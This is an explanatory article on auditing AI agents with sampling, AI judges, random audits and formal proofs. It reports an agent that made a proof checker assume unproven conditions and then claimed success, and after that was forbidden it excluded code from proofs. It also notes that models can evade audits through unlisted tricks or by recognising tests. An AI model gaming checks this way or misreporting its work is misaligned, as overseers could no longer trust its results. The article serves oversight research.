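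An overseer with 400 checks can best estimate the first agent's overall failure rate by checking about 180 flagged tasks and 220 unflagged ones, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. Sampling from all 10,000 tasks without using the flags would take about 443 checks to reach the same precision. A signal this weak is useful for deciding which tasks to inspect first, but it reduces the number of checks needed to measure the failure rate by only about a tenth.

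Splitting checks equally among confidence groups can be wasteful when many of the groups are small. Choi and colleagues simulated 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions. Giving every group the same number of checks produced a typical error of 4.6 percentage points. Allocating the checks in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.5, because the model had given most of its answers similar confidence scores.

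### When the cheap signal is another AI model

Developers often use a second AI model to judge an agent's work. They can measure the judge's error rates on a small sample that people have checked, then correct for those errors with the formula used for the urine test. This works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on new work.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of web-browsing agents in which this assumption failed badly. Three AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Longer runs may differ in other ways, so length may not be the cause. Either way, using error rates measured mostly on short runs would make an agent with long runs look much less successful than it is.

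Measuring the judge's errors separately for each kind of run helps, but it requires a lot of data. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 kinds of run, defined by length, type of task and use of tools. With 600 human-checked runs, the estimated success rates were off by 19 percentage points on average, and with 4,800 they were still off by 8. Randomly auditing 12% of each agent's runs reduced the error to about 2 points.

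That audit uses the judge's verdicts as a first guess and then corrects them. If every run has the same chance of an audit, the estimate is:

success rate = average prediction for all runs + average of (true result − prediction) for audited runs

For example, if the predicted success rate is 70% but the predictions overstate success by 8 points in the audited runs, the estimate is 62%. A bad judge makes the correction larger and less certain, but choosing the audited runs at random keeps it unbiased.

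The audit also protects against errors that the judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated several judges with strongly correlated errors (0.82) and, in another test, judges that all failed on the same 8% of items. Its estimates remained valid with people checking a limited share of the items. A majority vote among the judges would not have corrected errors that they all made.

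Using a model as a judge doesn't always reduce human work. Choi and colleagues compared two ways to estimate a model's accuracy. People either checked its answers directly, or a judge graded them and people checked only enough to measure the judge's error rates. On one set of exam questions, the judge reduced the number of human checks in 6 of 56 pairings of models, and on another set it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but relying on its verdicts would have taken four times as many human checks as direct checking. Because most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, a judge could score well while accepting many of the wrong ones. The comparison concerns multiple-choice questions, which people can check quickly with an answer key. It doesn't cover methods that combine a judge with direct checks of the same work.

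Judges can save more direct labels when the question is how long to keep testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a rule for stopping once the next session is unlikely to contain a new kind of failure. They tested it on the SWE-chat coding sessions, setting the threshold for that probability at 10%. Labelling every session directly took 3,045 sessions and the same number of labels. Combining a cheap labeller with random direct checks took only 896 direct labels, but 8,943 sessions. That is a good trade if running the agent costs much less than checking its work. The direct labels came from an AI model, so the experiment is evidence about how many labels are needed, not about whether an AI model can supply them.

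The rule works only if every real failure has some chance of a direct check, including those the labeller marks as fine. Otherwise the labeller could miss one type of failure every time, and no amount of testing would reveal it.

### Choosing a direct check and when to use it

A direct check should examine something the agent can't produce just by describing its work well. Examples include looking up the order for an online return and running a repaired program on new inputs. If a second model reads only the agent's summary, its judgment is another proxy signal. The pill estimate that Subbaraman and colleagues tested was also a proxy signal, even though researchers made it in person.

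Direct checks have errors too, and these matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 534 of the better agent's unflagged tasks at random and wrongly fails 1% of the good ones. The reviewer will report about eight failures, of which only three are real. A second person should therefore check every reported failure, which takes little work because there are so few. Correcting for missed failures takes more work, because someone has to recheck a sample of the passes to estimate how many were missed.

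With agents, the overseer can go further than random timing and choose which tasks to audit after the agent has finished them. The agent can't tell during a task whether it will be audited, because the overseer hasn't decided yet. Auditing real work also avoids the artificial details that let models recognise a simulated test. But these audits come too late to prevent harm from the tasks they cover, and an agent might still learn which kinds of work are hard for anyone to check.

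Ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for an overseer checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the answer seems clear, because each extra look is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating a 95% interval after every task. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 54% of the audits. Intervals designed for repeated looks did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. An overseer can use these intervals or fix the number of checks in advance. Neither approach allows for a change of agent, so the overseer needs to start a new audit when the model is updated.

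### Keeping corrections and unknowns separate

Overseers should store the original signal separately from later corrections. In India, separate records let Thomas and colleagues compare patients' calls with the doses that health workers entered. Separate records also make audits more efficient. About one in six of the people whom health workers cleared were not taking their pills, so an auditor who samples that group separately needs only about 16 random checks for a 95% chance of finding a non-adherent person, compared with 41 among callers. For an agent, the corresponding group would be flagged tasks that a person had approved. If the system overwrites "flagged" with "approved", nobody can sample that group later.

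Some checks will be inconclusive, perhaps because a log is missing or an outside service has changed since the agent used it. Suppose an auditor selects 200 tasks and finds 174 successes, 6 failures and 20 that nobody can assess. Excluding the 20 gives a failure rate of 3.3%. The true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 3%, if all 20 were successes, to 13%, if all were failures. South African patients without usable pillbox data dropped out at a high rate, which is a reason to take the higher figure seriously.

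### Using audit results without spoiling them

Developers will want to train the agent to avoid the failures an audit finds, and this can work well. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a model earned reward for writing programs that a proof checker accepted. A separate audit checked whether the model had cheated by changing the problem to an easier one or by telling the checker to accept a step without proof. A program caught doing the second scored worse than no program. By the end of training, violations had fallen to nearly zero on two sets of tasks and to 0.4% of submissions on a third.

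That result shows the model stopped using tricks the audit could detect. Part of the audit searches for a list of forbidden constructs, and the paper acknowledges that this part is only as good as the list. A model that had found an unlisted trick would also have a clean record, so the audit is itself subject to Goodhart's law.

A developer can get some of both benefits by randomly dividing the audited tasks in two before anyone sees the results, then using one half to guide training and the other to measure the failure rate without influencing it. This doubles the number of checks, and the developer needs fresh tasks after each round of training because the old results describe the agent as it was before that round. Measurement also works best with a different kind of check from the one used in training. If both halves are checked against the same list of forbidden constructs, the measurement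 will miss the same tricks that training missed.

### Deciding who responds

A flag is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it. At 15 minutes each, the 3,372 flagged tasks in the example would take one person about 21 working weeks. An overseer who doesn't have that much time should decide in advance which flags to review, who will review them and by when, and what happens to the rest. Chinese clinics often failed to follow an explicit rule for responding to missed doses, so the overseer should also record whether each response took place.

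The search for software flaws ran into this problem at two stages. According to Help Net Security, nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed 21,119 of the possible vulnerabilities by 22 May 2026, which Anthropic attributed to a shortage of people. Project maintainers had received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451, but only 97 fixes had been added to the software. Some fixes were probably still in progress, but finding more vulnerabilities would have helped users little until maintainers could fix the ones already reported.

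### What a machine-checked proof can replace

For some software, a mathematical proof can now replace a sample of direct checks. In formal verification, somebody writes a precise specification of what a program must do, and a small, trusted program checks a proof that the code satisfies it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, so the overseer doesn't have to test a sample of them. The overseer also doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, so an AI agent can write it.

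Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to make it crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that 239 test programs will finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 megabytes. The project took a few weeks, whereas this kind of work used to take experts years.

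The guarantee covers those 239 programs in a simplified model of one type of computer, running one thread at a time. The libraries may have bugs that the test programs never reach, and code that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes serious errors that proofs did not catch. AI agents wrote a collection of security software and proved 49,280 conditions about it. In a program for secure remote connections, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had written a specification for that formula. The error appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with OpenSSH, an independently written program. Standard test data revealed another error, in an encoding routine that was correct for the smallest version of an algorithm but wrong for larger ones.

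The agent also tried to get around the checker. When it couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted statements that made the checker assume them, then reported success. After the instructions forbade this, it excluded sections of code from the proof instead. Human review caught the inserted assumptions, and Philipp still relies on it to check the exclusions because some code legitimately has to be excluded. Even with that review, one component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer working by hand, though this is a single comparison.

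A program can also pass verification because its specification requires very little. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing method for generating verified code. On one set of problems, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be. For those programs, the checker had established only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined requirement, though this strict measure excludes useful requirements written directly into the program.

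A specification can include a requirement but state it too weakly. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of zero or more. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it. *DafnyCert* (2026) looks for such weaknesses automatically by making small changes to a program. If a changed program behaves differently but still passes verification, the specification allows more than one behaviour.

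Automatic checks of this kind can't show that a specification describes what the user wanted. *SWE-Proof* (2026) therefore adds an audit that looks for situations where a specification conflicts with the original request. The audit rejected between a third and a half of AI-written specifications when writing them was the models' main task, and nearly two-thirds when the models also had to do the rest of the work.

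"Verified" is thus another proxy signal for whether a program does what somebody wanted, and the sampling formula applies to it. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification. On one set of programming problems, 14.8% of its verified programs still failed tests that had been withheld from the system. At that rate, checking 19 randomly chosen verified programs would be enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one that fails.
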